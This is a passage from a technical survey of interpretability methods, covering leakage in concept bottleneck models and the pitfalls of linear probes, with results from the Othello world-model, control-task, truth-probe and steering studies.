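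On the bird photographs, this raised accuracy to 72.4 per cent, compared with 67.3 per cent for an ordinary hard CBM and 67.5 per cent for a soft one. After a user corrected five concepts, accuracy was 96.9 per cent, compared with 76.8 per cent for the ordinary hard CBM. A better model of how concepts combine can therefore more than make up for any accuracy lost by discarding the probabilities.

The latent classes are also discrete units, and one of them grouped several all-black birds from three different families. The analyst has to choose how many classes there are. Park tried between 1 and 200 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Most of the improvement in fit to the concept labels came at the low end of that range, but the fit kept improving up to 200, so no number of classes stood out as the obvious choice.

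#### Looking in the right place

A hard concept may also be correct for the wrong reason. Alshami and colleagues tested models on synthetic pictures of birds in which they had swapped one attribute for another. The models detected the new attribute only 28 to 34 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance. One explanation is that they recognise the species first and then predict its usual attributes. If so, the concepts don't explain how the models identified the bird.

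Maps of which pixels influenced each concept score support the same conclusion. On PartImageNet, only about 16 per cent of the positive influence fell on the labelled part, and on Pascal-Part about 5 per cent. The figures depend on the mapping method. On birds, one method gave 26 to 40 per cent and another 53 to 68 per cent. But on Pascal-Part, where the parts are small, every method gave less than 10 per cent.

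### Is leakage a fault?

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that leakage follows from the way researchers define CBMs. Training requires that someone could recover the concept from its score. It doesn't require that the score contain nothing else, which would mean

I(score; input | concept) = 0

In the worst case, a score could encode the entire image and still meet the training requirement. The name "bottleneck" is misleading because the training objective doesn't limit what information passes through.

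They add a penalty for anything in the score that the concept label can't predict. For a yes-or-no concept, the penalty pulls every "yes" towards a score of 3 and every "no" towards −3, so it removes leakage by making the scores nearly discrete. In the surgery example, all severe patients would get about the same score, and accuracy would return to 75 per cent.

To measure the effect, Almudévar and colleagues left some known properties of the images off the concept list. They then estimated how much the scores reduced uncertainty about these omitted properties once the concept labels were known.

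| Dataset | Hidden information, CBM | Hidden information, strong penalty | Accuracy, CBM | Accuracy, strong penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

In MPI3D and Shapes3D, the task was to name an object's shape, and the listed concepts predicted it poorly. The ordinary CBM still got almost every answer right. With the strong penalty, accuracy fell to roughly the level of hard designs, which reached 24 per cent on MPI3D and 30 per cent on Shapes3D. Almudévar and colleagues don't consider the drop a failure, because the lower accuracy reflects how much the concepts can explain.

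On photographs, the penalty removed much less of the hidden information. The measure also covers only the hidden properties, so it does not detect leakage of the answer itself. With a weak penalty on Shapes3D, hidden information fell to 2.5 per cent, but the model still named every shape correctly, so the answer must have been leaking.

The method also did worse when Alshami and colleagues tested it. On PartImageNet it reached 72 per cent accuracy, six times what is possible with the true labels, so it clearly still leaked information. On birds its concept accuracy was 72 per cent, compared with about 96 per cent in the original experiments. The penalty's strength needs tuning for each dataset, which may explain the difference.

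#### The case for leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that incomplete concept lists are normal, because labels are expensive and nobody can foresee every concept a task will need. The input then contains information about the answer that the concepts lack, so I(answer; input | concepts) is greater than zero. A model without leakage can't use this information, so forbidding leakage produces models too inaccurate for people to want to use.

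The alternative is what Espinosa Zarlenga calls benign leakage. It requires that the model have access to the extra information, and that this information be kept separate from the part of the representation that a user changes in an intervention. In the surgery example, one score would show whether the patient is severe, and a second, unnamed score would show where the patient falls within the severe half. A doctor could then confirm "severe" for the patient at 0.6 without changing the answer, because the second score would stay the same.

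Mahinpei and colleagues showed with their spare score that models don't reliably separate information this way by themselves. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore adds a term to the training objective that penalises any error left in the answer when all the concept scores are set to their true labels. This trains the model to use the concepts when they are correct and to get the rest of the information from elsewhere.

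Espinosa Zarlenga tested this on the bird photographs with only 22 concepts, using a model with 500 additional unnamed scores. Its accuracy was 73.3 per cent, compared with 47.6 per cent for a CBM whose answer part had learned only from true concept labels. The two models predicted the concepts about equally well. The leaky model also responded well to interventions, unlike some leaky models trained without the extra term.

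To check whether the leaky model still reasoned with the concepts, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five largest weights for each species in the two models. On average, 4.3 of the five matched, about as many as between two runs of the non-leaky model (4.5). Without the extra training term, only 2.0 matched.

This test shows that the named concepts have similar importance relative to one another, but it is weak evidence of how much the unnamed scores matter in total. If every score lies between 0 and 1, five weights of 1 can contribute at most 5, while five hundred weights of 0.05 could contribute up to 25 without any of them appearing in the top five. The 26-percentage-point increase in accuracy has to come from something other than the concept labels. A more direct test would set the unnamed scores to their averages and count how many answers change.

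Espinosa Zarlenga answers this kind of worry by arguing that a partial explanation is still useful. With an incomplete list of concepts, a non-leaky model can't fully explain the correct answer either, and it is wrong more often. This argument is good when accuracy matters most and users know the explanation is partial. It is weaker when someone relies on the concepts to rule out a bad reason for a decision, since that reason could be in the unnamed scores. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage may let a model exploit misleading correlations and may make interventions fail when new data differ from the training data, but treats the misleading correlations as a general problem of neural networks.

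The two sides are closer than a reader would expect from their titles. Almudévar and colleagues propose, as future work, an extra unnamed score to hold any information the task needs that the concepts lack. Both sides therefore want each named score to contain only its concept, and both would allow other information in a separate place. They disagree mainly about models that have no such place, where Almudévar and colleagues would accept lower accuracy and Espinosa Zarlenga would accept the leak.

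Concept embedding models make no such separation and can leak a great deal of information. They represent each concept by a list of numbers instead of a single score, so the part of the model that predicts the answer receives much more information. Parisini and colleagues cite an experiment on the bird photographs in which researchers removed up to 90 per cent of the concepts and the model's accuracy stayed essentially the same. Raising the weight on concept errors didn't help, because it made each list more informative about the other concepts as well as its own.

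## Linear probes and the labels they are trained on

A concept bottleneck model learns the analyst's concepts during training. A linear probe tests for them afterwards, in a model that never saw the labels, so it can fail because the analyst chose the wrong labels. The best-known example of this is a probe of a network that learned the board game Othello.

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move flips the opposing discs it encloses. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model was trained only on lists of moves, yet 99.99 per cent of its top predictions were legal. To test whether it represented the board, the researchers trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20 per cent of squares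 wrong, not much better than the 27 per cent error rate on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes got as few as 1.7 per cent wrong. Li and colleagues concluded that if the model represented the board, the representation was not a simple linear one.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) changed only the labels, calling a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent.

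| Probe | Labels | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 75% |
| Nonlinear | black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

A little algebra explains the difference. Let c be 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let t be 1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. The model represents m = c · t, which is 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". To recover the colour, a probe has to compute

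c = m · t

A linear probe can add m and t but can't multiply them, and m alone doesn't help predict colour if each player moves half of the time. The probe can still recognise empty squares, which make up about 53 per cent of the total. If it guessed the colour of the rest, it would be right about 76 per cent of the time overall, close to what both studies found.

The analyst chose both sets of labels, but "mine" and "yours" fit the model far better than the colours do. Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" or "yours" direction to the model's activations to flip one disc, then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The average number of errors fell from 2.72 without the intervention to 0.10 with it. Li and colleagues' nonlinear method, which used the colour labels, reached 0.12, so successful steering alone doesn't favour "mine" and "yours". Stronger evidence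 for these labels is that a single fixed direction is enough to steer the model with them, and that some attention heads attend only to one player's moves.

Even the better labels don't describe everything the model does. Late in the game, it often computes the legal moves before the layer where the whole board becomes readable. But the basic finding has held up. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game and found that they learned similar representations of the board.

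A probe can also score highly when its label is wrong. On black's turns, "mine" and "black" apply to the same discs. A linear probe trained only on those turns should therefore be almost perfect at detecting "black", but get nearly every disc wrong on white's turns.

### Information a model has but may not use

An accurate probe shows that a property can be read from the activations, but not that the model uses the property or divides its activations at the probe's boundary.

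In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) looked for cases where the probe and the model's output depend on different things. For example, a model given a toxic quotation inside a harassment report may detect the toxicity and still predict a harmless next word such as "removed". They broke the computation of Gemma 2 2B into sparse features using a transcoder, a relative of the SAE, and traced which features contributed to a toxicity probe's score and which contributed to the next word.

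Removing the features that mattered only to the probe cut its average score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next word. Removing those that mattered only to the next word changed it every time but moved the probe's score by less than 1. The two sets of features were less separate for a probe of truthfulness, where removing the probe's features changed the next word in 25 per cent of cases.

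Part of this separation arises because Palit and colleagues set aside the features that contributed to both. Removing these shared features lowered the toxicity score by 66 and changed the next word 38 per cent of the time. The next word is also a narrow test, since a model could use information about toxicity later in its answer. Still, the result shows that a probe's score can fall by more than half without any visible effect on the model's next word.

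### Testing a probe with random labels

A probe may also learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a test for this. They studied probes that read parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. These tags have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can only predict them by memorising which word has which tag. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity:

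selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on random labels

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes predicted the real tags equally well, but the large nonlinear one could learn almost any tags. Its 97.3 per cent accuracy is therefore weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Even the linear probe memorised a good deal. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2 per cent) than on its second (96.6 per cent), but more selective on the second (31.4 compared with 26.0). They may have been more accurate on the first layer only because it makes individual words easier to identify.

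*Probing via Prompting* (2022) gives reason to doubt that a high score on random tags must come from the probe. It tested a method that scored 74 per cent on these tags, which would make the method one of the less selective probes, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. A random tag depends only on the word, and the activation usually contains the word's identity, so a high score can reflect how clearly the activation identifies each word as well as how much the probe can memorise.

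The random labels also have to match the shortcut the analyst is worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would recover the right answer when copied into another run. Earlier activations worked more often, so a probe could score well from an activation's position in the reasoning alone. One control therefore gave every activation at a position the same random label, and another shuffled the real labels within each position. All 50 main probes beat the shuffled control.

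Barez and colleagues take high selectivity as a sign that the model represents the property. But a probe can pass these tests by detecting something that often accompanies the property. Horses often appear with grass, so a probe for "horse" that detects grass will do much better on real labels than on random ones.

### Different directions with similar accuracy

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, measured how well a probe can perform by relying on things that tend to appear with an object. They used ResNet50, an image classifier, and 148 objects such as cars and dogs. For each object, they trained a standard probe on 50 images with the object and 50 without it. They then collected images in which the probe wrongly detected the object, and trained a second probe to recognise those images.

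The second probe was trained without the object, yet it detected the object with 74 per cent accuracy on average, compared with 81 per cent for the standard probe and 50 per cent for guessing. The two probes' directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between the probes for "sink" and "toilet".

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues attribute most of the overlap to misleading correlations. Some of it may be less of a problem, because the images a dog probe wrongly labels as dogs often contain other animals, and fur and legs are part of what a dog looks like. But when the researchers replaced the backgrounds of the test images, the standard method's accuracy fell from 83 to 55 per cent. The unnatural look of pasted backgrounds probably explains some of the drop, but a probe that relied only on the object should have done better.

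#### Why the direction is not unique

With more dimensions than training examples, many directions fit the labels equally well. Suppose w separates 100 training images perfectly, and u is any direction perpendicular to all 100 activations. Then for every training image x,

(w + u) · x = w · x

Adding u changes none of the training scores, so the examples can't determine whether it belongs in the probe. In ResNet50, all 148 objects were perfectly separable in the training images. Logistic regression without a penalty on large weights has no best solution in that case, so the direction depends partly on the fitting algorithm. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that two common algorithms gave clearly different patterns of weights.

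The training method also affects which direction a probe finds. The simplest method is to subtract the average activation for examples without the concept from the average for examples with it. On ResNet50, this difference of means was 80 per cent accurate, compared with 83 per cent for logistic regression. The two methods' directions were almost the same with 10 training examples but differed with 50.

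The difference of means describes how the activations change on average when the concept is present, while a classifier is trained to find the direction that best separates the two groups. Suppose the averages differ by 1 in each of two dimensions, and both groups have a bell-shaped spread with a standard deviation of 1 in one dimension and 3 in the other. The difference of means points along (1, 1) and classifies 62 per cent of examples correctly. The best classifier gives less weight to the noisy dimension, so it points along (1, 1/9) and classifies 70 per cent correctly. The two directions are 39 degrees apart, although each is correct for its purpose.

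#### Two probes that agreed

In a model that recognises individual gorillas, the choice of method mattered much more. In *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?*, Nolting, Schild and colleagues (2026) trained probes to read an animal's sex from the model's activations, then tested them on gorillas that neither the model nor the probes had seen. The chance that a random male image scored higher than a random female one was 0.91 for logistic regression, nearly the same for a support vector machine (another way of fitting a linear boundary), but only 0.77 for the difference of means.

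In the later layers, the two fitted probes pointed in nearly the same direction. Their agreement is weak evidence that the model has only one direction for sex, because both methods choose a boundary by how well it separates the same labels. Theory also predicts that when the training examples are perfectly separable, as they were here, some versions of logistic regression move towards the same solution as a support vector machine.

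#### How much probes vary

Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights has a single best solution, so the random seed matters much less for a probe than for an SAE. The training examples and the strength of the penalty matter more. The published figures mostly describe how accuracy varies, which isn't the same as how the direction varies:

- Over five repeats on ResNet50, the accuracy of logistic regression had a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points.
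- Leaving one gorilla out of the training set changed the score by at most 0.016. The probe also still worked when Nolting and colleagues trained it on a single random image of each animal, which they repeated 32 times.
- Changing the penalty moved the gorilla score by only 0.008 on average in the later layers, although it changed which images shaped the probe most.

Comparing the gorilla model with the general image model it started from gives the clearest evidence that a probe's direction can change while its accuracy stays the same. Probes on the two models predicted sex with similar accuracy at every stage of the network, but the similarity between their directions fell from about 0.95 in the first layer to 0.25 in the last. Training may have caused part of this drop by rotating the whole activation space. In most layers, however, a probe from one model still worked on the other, and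 such transfers failed only near the output.

### Two labels for more than two cases

The gorilla probe also shows what can happen when researchers use a binary label for a gradual property. Nolting and colleagues labelled every adult as male or female. Mature males (silverbacks) mostly scored at one end of the probe's range and adult females at the other, with maturing males (blackbacks) in between. This fits the biology, since young males can be hard to tell from females by sight.

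The researchers conclude that the model represents sex on a graded scale. But each score was an average over many images of one animal. If half of a blackback's images scored as clearly male and half as clearly female, its average would also be in the middle. The scores of single images would distinguish between these two explanations.

The direction affects what the model does. When Nolting and colleagues pushed activations towards the other sex, the model's best match among other gorillas switched to that sex in 24 per cent of cases, compared with under 4 per cent for random directions.

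#### True, false and neither

Probes for truth usually have only two labels as well. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, argue that two labels leave no place for statements the model has no information about. They tested 16 language models on true statements, false statements and statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate."

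The two-label probes could abstain when the evidence was unclear, and abstaining counted as "neither". They still often classified the invented statements confidently as true or false. Some even confidently classified the words "the", "city" and "of" at the start of a sentence, before the sentence contained any claim that could be true or false.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad therefore trained separate probes for "true", "false" and "neither", and combined their scores. The combination was more accurate and carried over better to new subjects. They also found that the "true" and "false" directions were not opposites, and concluded that models don't represent truth and falsehood on a single axis.

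The improvement in accuracy is good evidence against using only two labels. The conclusion about the axis is less secure, because the third label can produce the same result. Suppose one coordinate represents truth and the other represents whether the model recognises the names in a statement:

- true statements at (1, 1)
- false statements at (−1, 1)
- invented statements at (0, 0)

True and false statements differ only along the first axis, where they lie in opposite directions. But the "true" probe also has to exclude the invented statements, so the probe with the widest margin points along (1, 1). The "false" probe points along (−1, 1), at right angles to the "true" probe, even though truth has only one axis. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad summarise the real probes' directions with a number that is 1 when they share a single axis and 2 when they are at right angles. For their method it was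 1.93.

A "neither" probe may also detect unfamiliar invented names instead of a lack of knowledge. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that the statements with invented names need further validation, and suggest using real events that happened after a model's training. Their definition of the three categories also starts from a continuous quantity. A statement counts as true if the model's support for it exceeds one threshold, false if its support for the opposite exceeds another, and neither if both fall short. Three labels fit better than two, but the analyst still chooses the thresholds.

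A single direction can be too narrow in another way. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found that refusal is better described by a multidimensional cone than by a single direction. Every direction in the cone influences refusal.

### Probes that predict a number

A classifier for "northern city" might give Rome and Oslo the same label, while a regression probe trained on latitude needs no categories and can place Oslo 18 degrees north of Rome.

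Regression probes need controls too. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) tested whether language models represent geography, and compared each regression probe with one trained on shuffled targets. It averaged the control over ten shuffles and reported

error reduction = 1 − (probe error / control error)

If a probe's average error were 400 kilometres and the control's were 2,000, the error reduction would be 0.8. A score of 0 would mean the probe did no better with the real locations than with shuffled ones.

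A good score still doesn't show that the model uses the analyst's scale. Suppose one direction predicts latitude and another predicts longitude:

latitude ≈ w₁ · x + b₁,  longitude ≈ w₂ · x + b₂

If the linear probes w₁ and w₂ predict latitude and longitude, then w₁ + w₂ predicts their sum, which measures roughly how far north-east a place is. Any other pair of axes would work about as well, so the probes' accuracy gives no reason to prefer latitude and longitude. Accuracy could distinguish between the two sets of labels in Othello because converting one into the other required multiplying variables together, whereas rotating a map only requires weighted sums, which a linear probe can compute.

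The number scale can also have a boundary of its own. Longitude runs from −180 to 180 degrees, so two places on either side of the 180-degree line can be neighbours on the ground but almost 360 degrees apart in the labels. The same thing happens to dates at New Year if the label is the day of the year. If the model represents such a quantity as a circle, an ordinary regression probe does poorly. For points spread evenly around a circle, the best linear prediction of the angle θ is 2 sin θ, which explains only

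2 / (π²/3) ≈ 61 per cent

of its variance, although the activation determines the angle exactly. Training one probe to predict sin θ and another to predict cos θ raises this to 100 per cent. A regression probe therefore keeps positions along a continuum only if the analyst describes the continuum in a form that a linear readout can follow.

### Do categories form triangles?

Some properties have no scale. Among mammals, birds and fish, for example, none lies between the other two. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) proposed in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* that language models represent such categories as the corners of a simplex, which is a triangle for three categories and a triangular pyramid for four. They also argued that general and specific concepts, such as "animal" and "bird", have directions at right angles in a suitable sense. They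 tested this on Gemma with 957 concepts from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words from general to specific.

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a 2025 reply, found that random, meaningless categories form simplices too. It also reproduced the shapes and right angles with a random, untrained version of the vectors the model uses to score possible next words.

We should expect triangles, pyramids and right angles in a space with thousands of dimensions. Any three points not on one line form a triangle, and any four not in one plane form a pyramid, whatever they stand for. Right angles are common because random directions in such a space are almost perpendicular. These shapes alone therefore can't show that a model has learned a category.

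The simplices' size might be more informative. A reader of an earlier post, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, repeated the test and found that random sets of words formed smaller simplices than animals did. This may be because unrelated vectors mostly cancel out when averaged. The average of 25 unrelated vectors of length 1 has a length of about 0.2, but if all 25 share a component of length 0.5, the average is at least 0.5 long. A larger simplex would then be evidence that words in the same category have something in common, but one reader's test is not enough to establish this.

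There are also theoretical reasons to expect real simplices. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) describes neural collapse, in which the activations for each category converge on one corner of a simplex in the last layer of a classifier. Later theory extends this to language models, because predicting the next word is a kind of classification. This collapse would be much stronger evidence of a real simplex than the shape formed by category averages, since there is no reason to expect the members of a random category to gather at one point.

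*Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (2026) still cites simplices as one reason for using safety classifiers with more complicated boundaries than a single hyperplane. That design may well be useful, but simplices give it little support until someone shows that they differ from random ones.

### Reading concepts separately and changing them separately

Even when separate probes can detect several concepts, it may not be possible to change one concept without affecting the others. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested this in Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B with generated sentences that varied in voice (active or passive), tense, sentiment and subject area. Each linear probe detected its own concept accurately and did no better than chance on the others, so by this measure the concepts were separate.

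The researchers intervened mainly on SAE latents. They found the latent that correlated most with each concept, raised its strength, and used probes on the last layer to measure how every concept changed. They scored selectivity by dividing the intended effect by the sum of the effects on all the other concepts. (This isn't Hewitt and Liang's measure of the same name.) Average scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, depending on the model and the SAE, so the side effects together were larger than the intended effect.

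The total covers seven to nine other values, such as "past tense" and "positive sentiment", so each side effect was usually smaller than the intended one. Mueller and colleagues also set each latent to five times its normal maximum, and a lower setting might have reduced the side effects. Still, nothing in the probe results had indicated that there would be any.

The side effects occurred because each latent affected several concepts by itself, not because the latents interfered with one another. Changing two latents at once produced almost exactly the sum of the two separate changes.

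Because these experiments steered latents, they don't measure what happens when someone steers with a probe's direction. A small example shows why that can also go wrong. Suppose a model represents two concepts by adding z₁ times (1, 0) and z₂ times (0.6, 0.8). The following probes read both strengths perfectly:

w₁ = (1, −0.75),  w₂ = (0, 1.25)

Adding w₁ to the activation to raise the first concept increases its score by w₁ · w₁ = 1.56, but it also changes the second concept's score by w₂ · w₁ = −0.94. The second score falls because w₁ is tilted away from the second concept's direction, which keeps the first score from depending on the second concept. To change only the first concept, we would have to add (1, 0), the direction the model uses for it.

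The difference of means recovers that direction if the two concepts vary independently, but in the truth experiments it had the weakest effect of the four methods. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad measured how much more each direction changed the probability of the correct word than that of a random word. The difference of means scored 0.16, compared with 0.44 for their own "true" probe. The experiments therefore don't support the simple rule that the independent case suggests, which is to use a classifier to read a concept and the difference of means to change it.
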